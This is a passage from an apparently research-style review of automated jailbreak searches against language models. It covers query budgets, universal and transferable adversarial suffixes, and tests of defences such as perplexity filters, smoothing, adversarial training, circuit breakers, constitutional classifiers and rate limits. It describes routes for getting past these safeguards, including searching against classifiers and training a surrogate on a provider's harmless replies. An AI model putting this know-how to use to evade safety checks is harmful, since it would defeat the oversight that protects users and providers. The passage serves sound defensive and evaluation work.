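On six open models, TriageFuzz succeeded on 88% to 96% of requests within 25 calls. GCG succeeded on at most 3% for any model, because 25 calls are far too few for a search that changes one token at a time. A small query budget therefore stops some attacks almost completely but barely hinders others.

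An automated judge labelled all these successes, and Chen and colleagues did not check its labels by hand. The judge could make an error on each of up to 25 attempts per request. If it wrongly flagged 2% of refusals as successes, a request refused 25 times would still have a 40% chance of being counted as a success. Such errors seem to have been rare, since GPTFuzz, an attack that varies handwritten templates, scored only 3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same judge and budget. The greater risk is that rewriting made a request milder and the judge counted a harmless answer as a success. Chen and colleagues argue that judge errors would not change the ranking of the attacks because the same judge scored them all, but an attack that rewrites requests more heavily could benefit more from this kind of error.

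Query counts from different papers are hard to compare. PAIR reached a 74% success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo within 25 calls in Chen and colleagues' tests, but 51% with an average of 37.7 calls in the table from Jawad and colleagues. The requests, judges and model versions differed between the two.

QROA adds meaningless tokens, ECHO edits words, and TriageFuzz has a language model rewrite phrases, so the fall from 25,000 calls to 1,000 and then to 25 does not show that token search became more efficient. The attacks with the lowest counts also do more of their work on models that the attacker runs, where no provider can count it. The strongest commercial targets in these tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both date from 2024, so the tests do not measure how many calls a direct attack on a current system would need.

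## Tests of reuse on new requests and other models

A search that takes 25,000 calls is expensive if it yields an answer to only one request. But if the resulting suffix also works on other requests or models, one person can pay for the search and anyone with the string can use it.

Suppose an attacker has 50 requests. Searching separately for each one at QROA's standard budget could take 1.25 million calls. If a universal suffix takes 20,000 calls to find and then works in one reply out of five, the attacker needs about five more calls per request, or about 20,250 in total. With 500 requests, the average falls to about 45 calls per request. If the attacker found the suffix on an open model running on their own computer, the target's provider sees none of the search.

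### One suffix for many requests

Jawad and colleagues tested reuse on new requests with a version of QROA whose reward is a suffix's average harm score over 20 requests. They then tried the best suffix on 50 requests not used in the search. The table gives ASR@20% and, for comparison, the results of searching separately for each request.

| Target | Universal suffix, 20 search requests | Universal suffix, 50 new requests | Separate search for each request |
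|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Vicuna-7B | 95% | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 90% | 68% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 44% | 44% |
| Llama-2-7B | 44% | 25% | 24% |

The last column uses the largest budget, 30,000 calls per request, except that the paper gives no budget for GPT-4-Turbo.

All five models were harder to jailbreak on the new requests. The search probably overfitted, adapting the suffix to its own 20 requests. A suffix's average score on those requests depends on how well it works in general and how well it happens to suit those 20. Choosing the highest average favours suffixes that do well in both ways, but only the general effect carries over to new requests. Replies that scored well by chance during the search inflate the first column in the same way.

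The size of the gap is uncertain because each of the 20 search requests is worth five percentage points. Only the 22-point gap on GPT-4-Turbo is more than twice its standard error. When Jawad and colleagues set the temperature to 0, the GPT-4-Turbo gap reversed, to 50% on the search requests and 60% on the new ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 80% on both sets, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 50% to 42%. Some of the percentages also cannot come from single runs of the stated size, since 96% of 20 and 25% of 50 are not whole numbers. The paper does not explain this.

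More surprisingly, one universal suffix did at least as well on new requests as separate searches did on the requests they were run on. The 20-point advantage on GPT-4-Turbo is about twice its standard error, and the other differences are small. One possible reason is that 20 requests give a search more feedback. A search on a single difficult request may get only refusals, whereas a search on 20 can improve on the easier ones and find a suffix that also works on some of the harder ones. If the main obstacle is a general tendency to refuse, tailoring the suffix to each request may add little.

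The universal search was also inexpensive. Its budget was 20,000 queries, which would cost $2.40 at the price Jawad and colleagues paid for GPT-3.5. Testing a suffix takes 20 calls, so the search could test at most 1,000 suffixes. The paper leaves unclear, however, whether the limit applies to calls or suffixes. If it applies to suffixes, the search could have made up to 400,000 calls at a cost of $48. Either cost is small when spread over many requests.

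ASR@20% does not measure success on a single call, although Jawad and colleagues describe the result as "one-query jailbreaks". The results at temperature 0, where replies hardly vary, are a better guide and suggest single-call success rates on new requests of about 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 60% for GPT-4-Turbo and 42% for GPT-4o-mini.

The results also lack a baseline without a suffix. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) observe in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* that Vicuna answers some harmful requests without any attack, so the suffix may not account for all of Vicuna's 90%.

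### Prompts found on one model and used on another

Early results suggested that attacks transfer easily between models. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), suffixes that GCG found on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1.

Nurlanov and colleagues tried to improve transfer by running RAILS on several open models at once. GCG has difficulty doing this when the models divide text into different tokens, because its gradients refer to one model's vocabulary. RAILS needs only a score from each model, so the models can split the same suffix differently. The search adds up the scores, giving more weight to models it has not yet jailbroken. The attacker then sends up to 20 of the resulting prompts per request to the target, without further search.

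| Models used for the search | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini Pro 1.5 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 51.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Qwen | 70.7% | 22.0% | 9.8% |
| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 | 51.2% | 22.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 51.2% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 41.5% | 22.0% |

The paper's headline figures are 82.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% for Gemini Pro and 22.0% for GPT-4 Turbo, but no single set of prompts achieved all three. The first two come from the combination with Llama 2, which reached only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker who did not know which combination would work better on a target would have to try both.

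Nurlanov and colleagues take the rise from 12.2% to 22.0% as confirmation that transfer comes mainly from searching across different vocabularies. The evidence for this is weak. Each percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 41, so the rise is from five requests to nine. It also came from replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3, not from adding a model, and the same change reduced success on the other two targets. The evidence for combining models is stronger on Gemini Pro, where the best single source succeeded on 13 requests and the best combination on 21.

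All three targets date from 2023 or 2024, and the experiments did not test separate input or output filters.

Wu and colleagues tested transfer on a larger scale with ECHO's edited requests. They kept the 25 best prompts for each of 520 requests and tried them on four other open models. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 worked, according to the HarmBench classifier. Bold figures are for the model on which the search ran.

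| Search ran on | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | **82%** | 65% | 61% | 31% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | **89%** | 61% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 61% | **80%** | 35% | 31% |
| Llama-2-13B | 53% | 51% | 54% | **75%** | 53% |
| Llama-2-7B | 55% | 55% | 53% | 53% | **78%** |

Transferred prompts always did worse than prompts found on the target, by 18 to 50 points, but they still worked on at least a quarter of requests for every pair of models. Wu and colleagues conclude that the prompts contain adversarial structure that is not specific to the source model. That is plausible, but 25 randomly edited versions of each request would also succeed sometimes. Comparing the transferred prompts with such versions would show how much of their success comes from the search.

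### Why prompts transfer

Zou and colleagues suggested that GCG's suffixes worked well on GPT models because Vicuna, one of their source models, had been trained on ChatGPT's replies. If that were the main reason, Vicuna should be an especially good source of attacks on GPT-3.5. In the RAILS experiments, however, prompts found on Vicuna worked on 21 of 41 requests, compared with 29 for Qwen and 28 for Llama 2. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't support the explanation.

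ECHO's results for the two Llama 2 models fit the idea better. Prompts from one worked on the other about 53% of the time, while prompts from the three newer models worked on the Llama 2 models 27% to 35% of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute this to shared alignment training. The two models also have similar designs and share other training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) provide more direct evidence by making models more alike and measuring the effect. They started with 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and generated ten replies to each prompt from every model. They defined a prompt's strength on a model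 as the average harm score of the ten replies.

To compare two models, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. They then measured how far the two models' lists overlapped:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}.$$

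$G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of these neighbouring pairs in the two models. A score of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they have no pairs in common. The prompts were harmless, so the score does not depend directly on how the models refuse.

When two models were very similar, a prompt's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. When they were less similar, the prediction was good in some cases and poor in others. This relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Similarity therefore seems to help transfer but not to be necessary for it.

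Angell and colleagues then intervened by training a source model to imitate a target's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained it on its own refusals of harmful requests, so that it would not forget how to refuse. When a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters learned from a Gemma model with 27 billion, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours out of 100 to about 59. Jailbreaks that were strong on the trained source then transferred better to the target. Transfer also improved for the other two pairs of models, and for new GCG suffixes found on the trained sources.

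This is the best evidence that common training material contributes to transfer, since the source became a better stand-in for the target after training on the target's replies. It also suggests that an attacker could collect ordinary answers from a commercial model, train a source model on them, and run the search there. The provider would see tens of thousands of harmless questions and almost no harmful ones. However, the targets in these experiments were open models. Training a source on a different model's harmless replies would be a useful control, because any further training can change which prompts jailbreak the source.

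Ball and colleagues looked instead at how suffixes affect refusal inside a model. On each of four open models, they used GCG to find 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 requests, and tested every suffix on the other requests. They built on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that many models have a "refusal direction", which is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

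The "suffix push" measures how far a suffix moves the model away from refusal:

$$\text{push} = \langle a_{\text{request}}, v\rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + suffix}}, v\rangle.$$

Here $v$ is the refusal direction, and $a$ stands for the activations with and without the suffix. The angle brackets denote the activations' component along $v$, multiplied by the length of $v$. The push is positive if the suffix weakens the refusal signal.

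A larger push went with more successful reuse on all four models, and the size of the push was the strongest predictor on all but Vicuna. On Vicuna, the strongest predictor was how strongly the request activated the refusal direction before the suffix was added. With the other measures at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 37 on Llama 2 and about three on Llama 3.2.

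Similarity of meaning between requests mattered much less, and explained at most about 5% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request GCG had made them for but worked on others. This helps explain why QROA could find a universal suffix from only 20 requests. If a suffix mainly weakens a general refusal signal, it does not need to suit the subject of the request.

The push is less useful for predicting transfer to a new model, because researchers calculate it from activations on the same request and suffix whose outcome they want to predict. A large push partly describes how a refusal failed, but it doesn't explain why one string should weaken the refusal signal in two separately trained models. The push again predicted success for suffixes moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. Ball and colleagues found no significant predictors for suffixes moved from Qwen to Llama 3.2, probably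 because very few of them worked.

They also tested whether the relation was causal by changing GCG's objective to favour a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the share of successful combinations of suffix and request rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings. The increase supports a causal role, but a suffix made for one request still rarely works on others when the model is hard to jailbreak. QROA's universal search avoids some of this problem by rewarding success on many requests from the start.

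Overfitting to the source model also limits transfer. In the RAILS experiments, longer suffixes worked best on the model used for the search, but shorter ones transferred better. Nurlanov and colleagues suggest that longer strings exploit details of the source model's attention or tokenization. On average, suffixes found on several models kept 84.0% of their tokens when another model tokenized the text, compared with 81.1% for suffixes found on one. This three-point difference seems too small to explain much of the improvement in transfer.

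Differences in how readily models refuse complicate all these explanations. In ECHO, prompts from the Llama 2 models worked for over half the requests when used on newer models, but prompts from the newer models did much worse on Llama 2. Ball and colleagues found a similar imbalance between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Prompts that work on a model that refuses more often may be stronger, or the other model may be easier to jailbreak. But strength alone does not explain ECHO's results, since Qwen was more vulnerable to prompts from Gemma and Llama 3.1 than to prompts from Llama 2. This fits Angell and colleagues' conclusion that prompt strength and model similarity both matter.

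### Evidence on current closed models

Transfer was much weaker when Wu and colleagues tested ECHO's prompts on GPT-5.4, a far newer model than RAILS's targets. They tested 100 requests, using prompts found by searching only on Llama-2-7B. According to the HarmBench classifier, the top-ranked prompt never worked, and at least one of 25 prompts worked on 10 requests. The 95% confidence interval for that 10% success rate is about 5% to 18%.

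StrongREJECT, the other judge, gave an average score of 0.165 with one prompt and 0.564 with the best of 25. Even if it gave the maximum score of 1 to all ten HarmBench successes, the best replies to the other 90 requests must have averaged about 0.52. StrongREJECT therefore rated many replies as substantially harmful even though the HarmBench classifier counted them as failures. Taking the highest of 25 scores also inflates the average, because it favours replies that the judge mistakenly scored too high. Wu and colleagues' human reviewers checked replies from two open models but not from GPT-5.4, so it is unclear which judge is more accurate here.

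A direct search could succeed more often than transferred prompts, because it can learn from the target's replies, whereas transferred prompts are fixed in advance. An attacker could also use the transferred prompts as a starting point. If the HarmBench labels are right, the 10% transfer rate is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum for an attacker with access to the same system and enough calls, though how much higher a direct search would get is unknown. Llama-2-7B may also have been a poor source, because it is small and several generations older than the target. Commercial systems can add separate safety classifiers, so an outside tester cannot tell from a failed prompt whether the model or another part of the system stopped it.

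No experiment with QROA, RAILS or ECHO ran a search directly on a closed model released in 2026. The newest models that Jawad and colleagues tested directly, such as GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024. Davies and colleagues searched directly against the input classifier that screens prompts to GPT-5, but getting past a classifier is a different task from making the model comply. Researchers in this line of work have therefore not measured how often a direct token search succeeds on the newest closed models or how many queries it needs.

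Other kinds of jailbreak still work on recent systems. The Indian Express reported in 2026 that researchers in Italy had bypassed the safety controls of 31 AI systems by writing requests in poetic language. It also reported that the security firm LayerX had got Claude to attack a computer network by describing the task as an authorised security test. These attacks show that refusal training remains incomplete, but because they reword the request in ways a person can understand, they don't show that a token search would be a practical way to find the gaps. An Anthropic spokesperson told the newspaper that Claude has several layers of protection and that bypassing one does not bypass the others.

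## Tests of defences that act on each prompt or reply

A provider can screen each prompt, alter it before the model reads it, retrain the model to resist attacks, or screen each reply. A useful test of a defence measures how many attacks it stops, how many ordinary requests it blocks and how much compute it adds. The result depends heavily on whether the attacker in the test knows about the defence.

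### Perplexity filters

Token search often produces gibberish, which a filter can detect by measuring how improbable the text is. The filter runs a language model over the prompt and calculates its perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30. The filter blocks prompts above a chosen threshold.

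Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short suffix. Suppose 90 ordinary tokens have a probability of 1/30 each, and ten suffix tokens have a probability of 1/50,000 each. The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 63, but the suffix alone has a perplexity of 50,000. Some filters therefore calculate perplexity separately for short stretches of text, called windows.

In a 2023 experiment by Jain and colleagues, a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 79% to 0%. Jawad and colleagues, who cite this result, tested QROA on 40 AdvBench requests after changing its reward to take the filter into account. QROA's success rate fell only from 78% (31 requests) without the filter to 58% (23 requests) with it. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 58% rate is wide, from about 42% to 71%.

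The two experiments show that testing a fixed filter against an attacker who is unaware of it can greatly overstate the protection it gives. They do not show that QROA is inherently better than GCG at getting past filters, because only QROA's attacker took the filter into account. Jawad and colleagues do not report how many ordinary prompts their filter would have blocked.

Attacks written in fluent language can pass the filter without any such adjustment. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, although 346 of them were successful jailbreaks. The paper calls this a failure of deployment rather than design, because the detector's creators had warned that it would not catch such attacks.

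Automated suffix searches can also produce fluent text. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) lists three attacks, AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST, whose prompts overlap with ordinary ones in perplexity. Any perplexity threshold low enough to block the attack prompts in that overlap would also block some ordinary prompts.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic. It also reports a test of a perplexity filter on emails containing hidden instructions for Google's Gemini model. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens, but poorly against one that wrote readable text.

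### Adaptive evaluation

The QROA experiment is a small example of adaptive evaluation, in which the tester knows how a defence works and designs the attack to beat it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they did not exploit scoring errors.

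They attribute the gap to how researchers usually test defences. Many reuse a fixed list of known attack prompts, and others run a general-purpose attack such as GCG with little compute and without adapting it to the defence. A defence can do well on either test by blocking the attacks its designers expected.

Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker, as an experiment on MELON shows. MELON protects AI agents against instructions hidden in the documents they read. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. A search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 76% of cases without knowledge of MELON, and in 95% when the attacking model knew the paper and its implementation. The search was strong even without that knowledge, so the quality of the attack also mattered.

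These results apply only partly to token search. Two of the 12 defences were designed to stop jailbreaks and the rest to stop prompt injection. Most of the successful attacks came from people or language models writing readable text. Nasr and colleagues used GCG against only one defence and describe current gradient-based attacks as unreliable. A defence that fails against their strongest attack might therefore still stop a search that swaps single tokens.

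Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on compute, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much compute that would take. They argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. The effort an attack takes still matters to a provider, however. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke every leading system they examined, but that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. A test that records only whether an attack eventually succeeds would not show that improvement.

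### Randomised copies and a vote

A suffix that depends on an exact string of tokens may stop working if a few characters change. Randomised smoothing defences, such as SmoothLLM (2023), use this weakness. They make several copies of the prompt, change random characters or tokens in each, and run the model on all of them. If most replies are refusals, the user receives a refusal. Otherwise, the user receives one of the replies that complied.

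A simplified calculation shows when the vote helps. Suppose the defence makes nine copies and changes each token with 10% probability, and the attack works on a copy only if all the tokens it depends on are unchanged. If it depends on $k$ tokens, it works on a given copy with probability $0.9^k$. It must work on at least five copies to win the vote.

| Tokens the attack depends on | Works on one copy | Wins the vote |
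|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 17% |
| 3 | 73% | 93% |

The vote halves the fragile attack's success rate but makes the sturdier attack succeed more often, because a majority vote makes the likelier outcome even more likely. An attack that rewords the request in ordinary language may depend even less on particular tokens, so random changes may hardly affect it.

An attacker who searches against the defended system can look for suffixes that survive smoothing, since the rewards already reflect the vote. But the vote makes such a search harder to start. If an early suffix works on only one copy in ten, it earns a reward on one call in ten without the defence, but wins the vote only about once in 1,100 calls. Smoothing could therefore leave a search with only zero rewards for much longer.

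With nine copies, this protection requires about nine times the compute, and its random changes can damage a harmless prompt, for example by altering a number in a mathematics problem. Making fewer changes does less damage but leaves more suffixes intact. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested uses this method, so their results don't show how well it withstands an informed attacker.

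### Training against attacks

Adversarial training teaches a model to refuse prompts that have already jailbroken it. In its full form, the developer chooses the model's weights $\theta$ by solving

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\max_{x \in X} L(\theta, I + x)\Big].$$

$L$ is a loss that is high when the model complies with the harmful request $I$, and $X$ is the set of suffixes an attacker might add. Computing the inner maximum requires finding the worst suffix for the current model, so the search has to run again as the weights change.

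That takes a lot of compute for language models. In its original configuration, GCG evaluates 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 candidates to produce one suffix. Searching once for each of 1,000 requests would take 256 million evaluations. Many developers therefore collect a set of attacks in advance and train on those, which replaces $X$ with a short list of strings that worked on an earlier model.

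Nasr and colleagues found that training a model against a fixed set of attacks protected it poorly against new ones. On the standard test for MetaSecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, 2% of attacks got past it, compared with 96% under their search. Their attack on StruQ, a similar defence, worked in every case they tried. They compare this with research on image classifiers, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed. Those classifiers became meaningfully robust only when the attacks were optimised during training, and then only against the kinds of attack used.

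RPO, one of the two jailbreak defences in the study, uses known attacks to optimise a protective text that the provider adds to every prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. On HarmBench requests, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and GCG succeeded 96% of the time. The GCG result shows that a token search can beat a defence built from earlier attacks, at least when the attacker can compute gradients.

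Circuit breakers, the other jailbreak defence, are meant to work even against unfamiliar prompts. Training pushes the model's internal activations away from those of the original model on harmful replies, and keeps them close on harmless text. If the model later begins a harmful reply, its activations should differ so much from the original's that the reply becomes incoherent, whichever prompt led to it.

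Geisler and colleagues had already got past circuit breakers about half the time, and Nasr and colleagues' trained attacking model reached 100% on HarmBench requests. The second attack shows that training on harmful replies had not made them impossible to elicit. It used the target's log-probabilities as well as a harm classifier's score, so it does not show what an attacker who sees only replies could achieve.

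Retraining is attractive despite these results because the retrained model needs no extra compute to answer a user. But it may give worse ordinary answers, or refuse more harmless requests that resemble the attacks.

### Classifiers on prompts and replies

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and use separate classifiers to block harmful prompts or replies. Using both kinds together is hard for a suffix attack to defeat, because the harmful request is still visible to the input classifier, and a suffix that gets past it must also make the model comply without the output classifier recognising the reply as harmful. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers could lower ECHO's success on commercial systems.

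A classifier is also a model, so an attacker can search against it. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors of prompt injection, most of them small language models. Their search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The search received each detector's confidence score, which an ordinary attacker might not see. Many of the successful attacks looked harmless out of context, so a detector could not block them without also blocking ordinary text more often. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

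Adding a second classifier can expose attacks that fool only the first. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes watching for sustained disagreement between the two. But when an attacker had both classifiers' weights and optimised against them together, the attack fooled both on 11 of 20 prompts. The method is most useful when the attacker does not know or cannot copy the second classifier.

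Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on larger classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a set of written rules describing permitted and forbidden content. A language model used the rules to generate example prompts and replies. The researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques, then trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies. After each token, the reply classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

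They tested two versions of the system. For the prototype, they offered 405 people up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, no submitted method got answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product.

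The improved version used smaller classifiers and focused on chemical weapons. On automatically generated jailbreak attempts unlike those in its training data, it cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of topics, the false refusal rate was about 1.74%.

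The automated test used prompts prepared in advance, so it was less demanding than a new search against the improved system. The contest with the prototype was closer to an adaptive evaluation because participants knew how the system was built and could try again after being blocked. One participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but a software error outside the classifiers had let users see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply.

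*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier did not recognise it. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%.

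The researchers solved this with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. To reduce the computation it needed, they first put a smaller classifier in front of it, then replaced that smaller classifier with a linear probe. The probe calculates a weighted sum of activations the protected model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. It sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. More false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it does not refuse anything by itself.

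In the table, an attack counts as high-risk if, for more than five of eight questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
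| Probe, then larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in compute is much clearer than the gain in robustness. At the oldest system's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The rewards and questions also changed between tests. The results are consistent with an improvement in robustness but do not establish its size.

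The last column measures compute relative to the oldest classifier system, not to the model it protects. If that system added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, as in the 2025 test, the newest would add less than 1%. The paper's introduction compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the table gives a rate of 0.073% for the older design when rebuilt for this study. The improvement for ordinary users is therefore smaller than the comparison with 2025 suggests. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the rate of false refusals in that traffic is probably below 0.05%.

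No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the probe system or for the version with a small classifier in front. Cunningham and colleagues report, however, that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with the small classifier, using automated tools and considerable effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute said it believed its Boundary Point Jailbreaking attack was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, and recommended adding monitoring across many queries.

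These classifiers also cover only a few subjects. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs to recognise help with weapons of mass destruction, whereas AdvBench, QROA's usual test set, includes requests about fraud, violence and invasions of privacy. Their results therefore do not show how often QROA would succeed on AdvBench if a provider added classifiers for those subjects.

### QROA's surrogate as a screen

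Jawad and colleagues suggest as future work that a defender could use QROA's surrogate model to filter out adversarial suffixes, but they did not test the idea. The defender would run the search on its own model and keep the surrogate, a network that learns during the search which suffixes score well. The surrogate has fewer than 70,000 trained parameters, so checking a prompt would take very little compute.

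The surrogate would need substantial changes before a provider could use it to block prompts. It takes a suffix of fixed length as input, but a provider receives whole prompts and does not know where a suffix might begin. It is also trained only on strings tried during the search, which include no examples of how ordinary users end their messages, so it could give a harmless ending a high score simply because nothing in its training data resembled it. If it wrongly blocked 1% of a million ordinary prompts, there would be 10,000 mistaken refusals.

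An attacker could also search against the model and the screen together. Suffixes that the screen caught would get no reward, so the search would shift towards suffixes it missed. The surrogate might be more useful as the first stage of a cascade like Anthropic's, where a false alarm leads to a closer check instead of a refusal. To find out, researchers would have to measure how many suffixes from new searches the surrogate catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, and then run QROA again with the screen in place.

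## Defences that act on the search

A token search needs many calls to the target model and a reward that differs between similar suffixes. A provider can make each reply less informative, so that the search needs more calls, or make large numbers of calls slow, expensive or easy to notice. These measures can stop a search even if no single prompt looks like an attack.

### Limiting what each reply reveals

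The simplest measure is to withhold log-probabilities. Some developers use them to judge how confident a model is in an answer, but a provider can still offer them to approved customers. Withholding log-probabilities does nothing against QROA or ECHO, which use only the text of the reply.

A provider can also make refusals uniform. Refusals vary, and some include a little relevant information, which a graded reward can treat as progress. If the user gets the same fixed sentence whether the input filter, the model or the output filter stopped the request, every blocked request earns the same score. A search that has met only refusals then has no differences in score to guide it, which is the flat-reward problem QROA had on Llama 2. Response times would have to match too, because a filter that blocks a prompt before the model runs can answer sooner. The drawback is that ordinary users no longer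 learn why the system refused or how to rephrase a legitimate question.

An attacker who receives a uniform refusal still learns that the attempt failed, which can be enough to improve later attempts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) tested attackers who split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests and combined the answers, learning only whether the service had allowed or blocked each request. An attacker who used Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method, to choose how to present the requests succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who kept to a single approach. Uniform refusals are therefore most useful early in a search, before any attempt has succeeded.

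### Adding randomness

Suppose two suffixes succeed in about half of replies, but their success rates differ by five percentage points. The sample-size formula used earlier to compare rewards gives

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(0.25+0.25)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

calls per suffix, for a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no result with a 50% success rate. At that price, QROA's standard budget of 25,000 calls would cover about 16 suffixes.

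A search can work with less certainty than a scientific test requires. With 100 calls per suffix, it would pick the better of the two about 76% of the time, and it can still make progress despite the wrong picks.

A surrogate model further reduces the number of calls an attack needs by pooling evidence from many suffixes. In the toy program that shows a green or red light for each string, suppose that ten possible changes to a string each raise the chance of green by five percentage points, from 25% with none of them to 75% with all ten. Testing the changes one at a time would take about 3,140 calls each, or 31,400 in total. If every call instead uses a random mix of the ten changes, about half the calls include any given change and half do not, so the same 3,140 calls can test all ten. Mixing the changes does not make the results noisier, because the variance of a yes-or-no result never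 exceeds 0.25.

A surrogate does something similar by fitting one model to all the replies. The benefit depends on a token having much the same effect in different suffixes, which the QROA experiments did not measure. If tokens do have consistent effects, noise added by the provider hinders a search with a surrogate much less than one that evaluates every suffix separately.

A provider could add noise by refusing at random. If it refused half of the requests it would otherwise comply with, two suffixes with success rates of 50% and 55% would fall to 25% and 27.5%. Telling them apart would take about 4,850 calls per suffix, roughly three times as many as before. But an attacker who already had the first suffix would need only twice as many tries to succeed, four on average instead of two.

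No provider could refuse half of all harmless requests, so it would have to limit random refusals to requests it already found suspicious. Refusing every time gives better protection against clearly harmful requests, so randomness makes most sense for borderline ones, where the provider does not want to refuse everyone. There is little evidence on how well this works against strong attacks, and Davies and colleagues note that they did not test their own attack on highly random classifiers.

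### Rate limits and suspended accounts

A rate limit caps the number of calls an account can make in a given time. At 100 calls a day, QROA's standard budget would take 250 days to use up. The average ECHO search, which Wu and colleagues put at 877 calls, would take nine days, and TAP's 23 calls would fit into one day. But a limit this strict would make the service useless to a company whose software sends thousands of requests an hour. A provider can start new accounts on a low limit and raise it as they build up a record, but an attacker with ten accounts can search ten times as fast.

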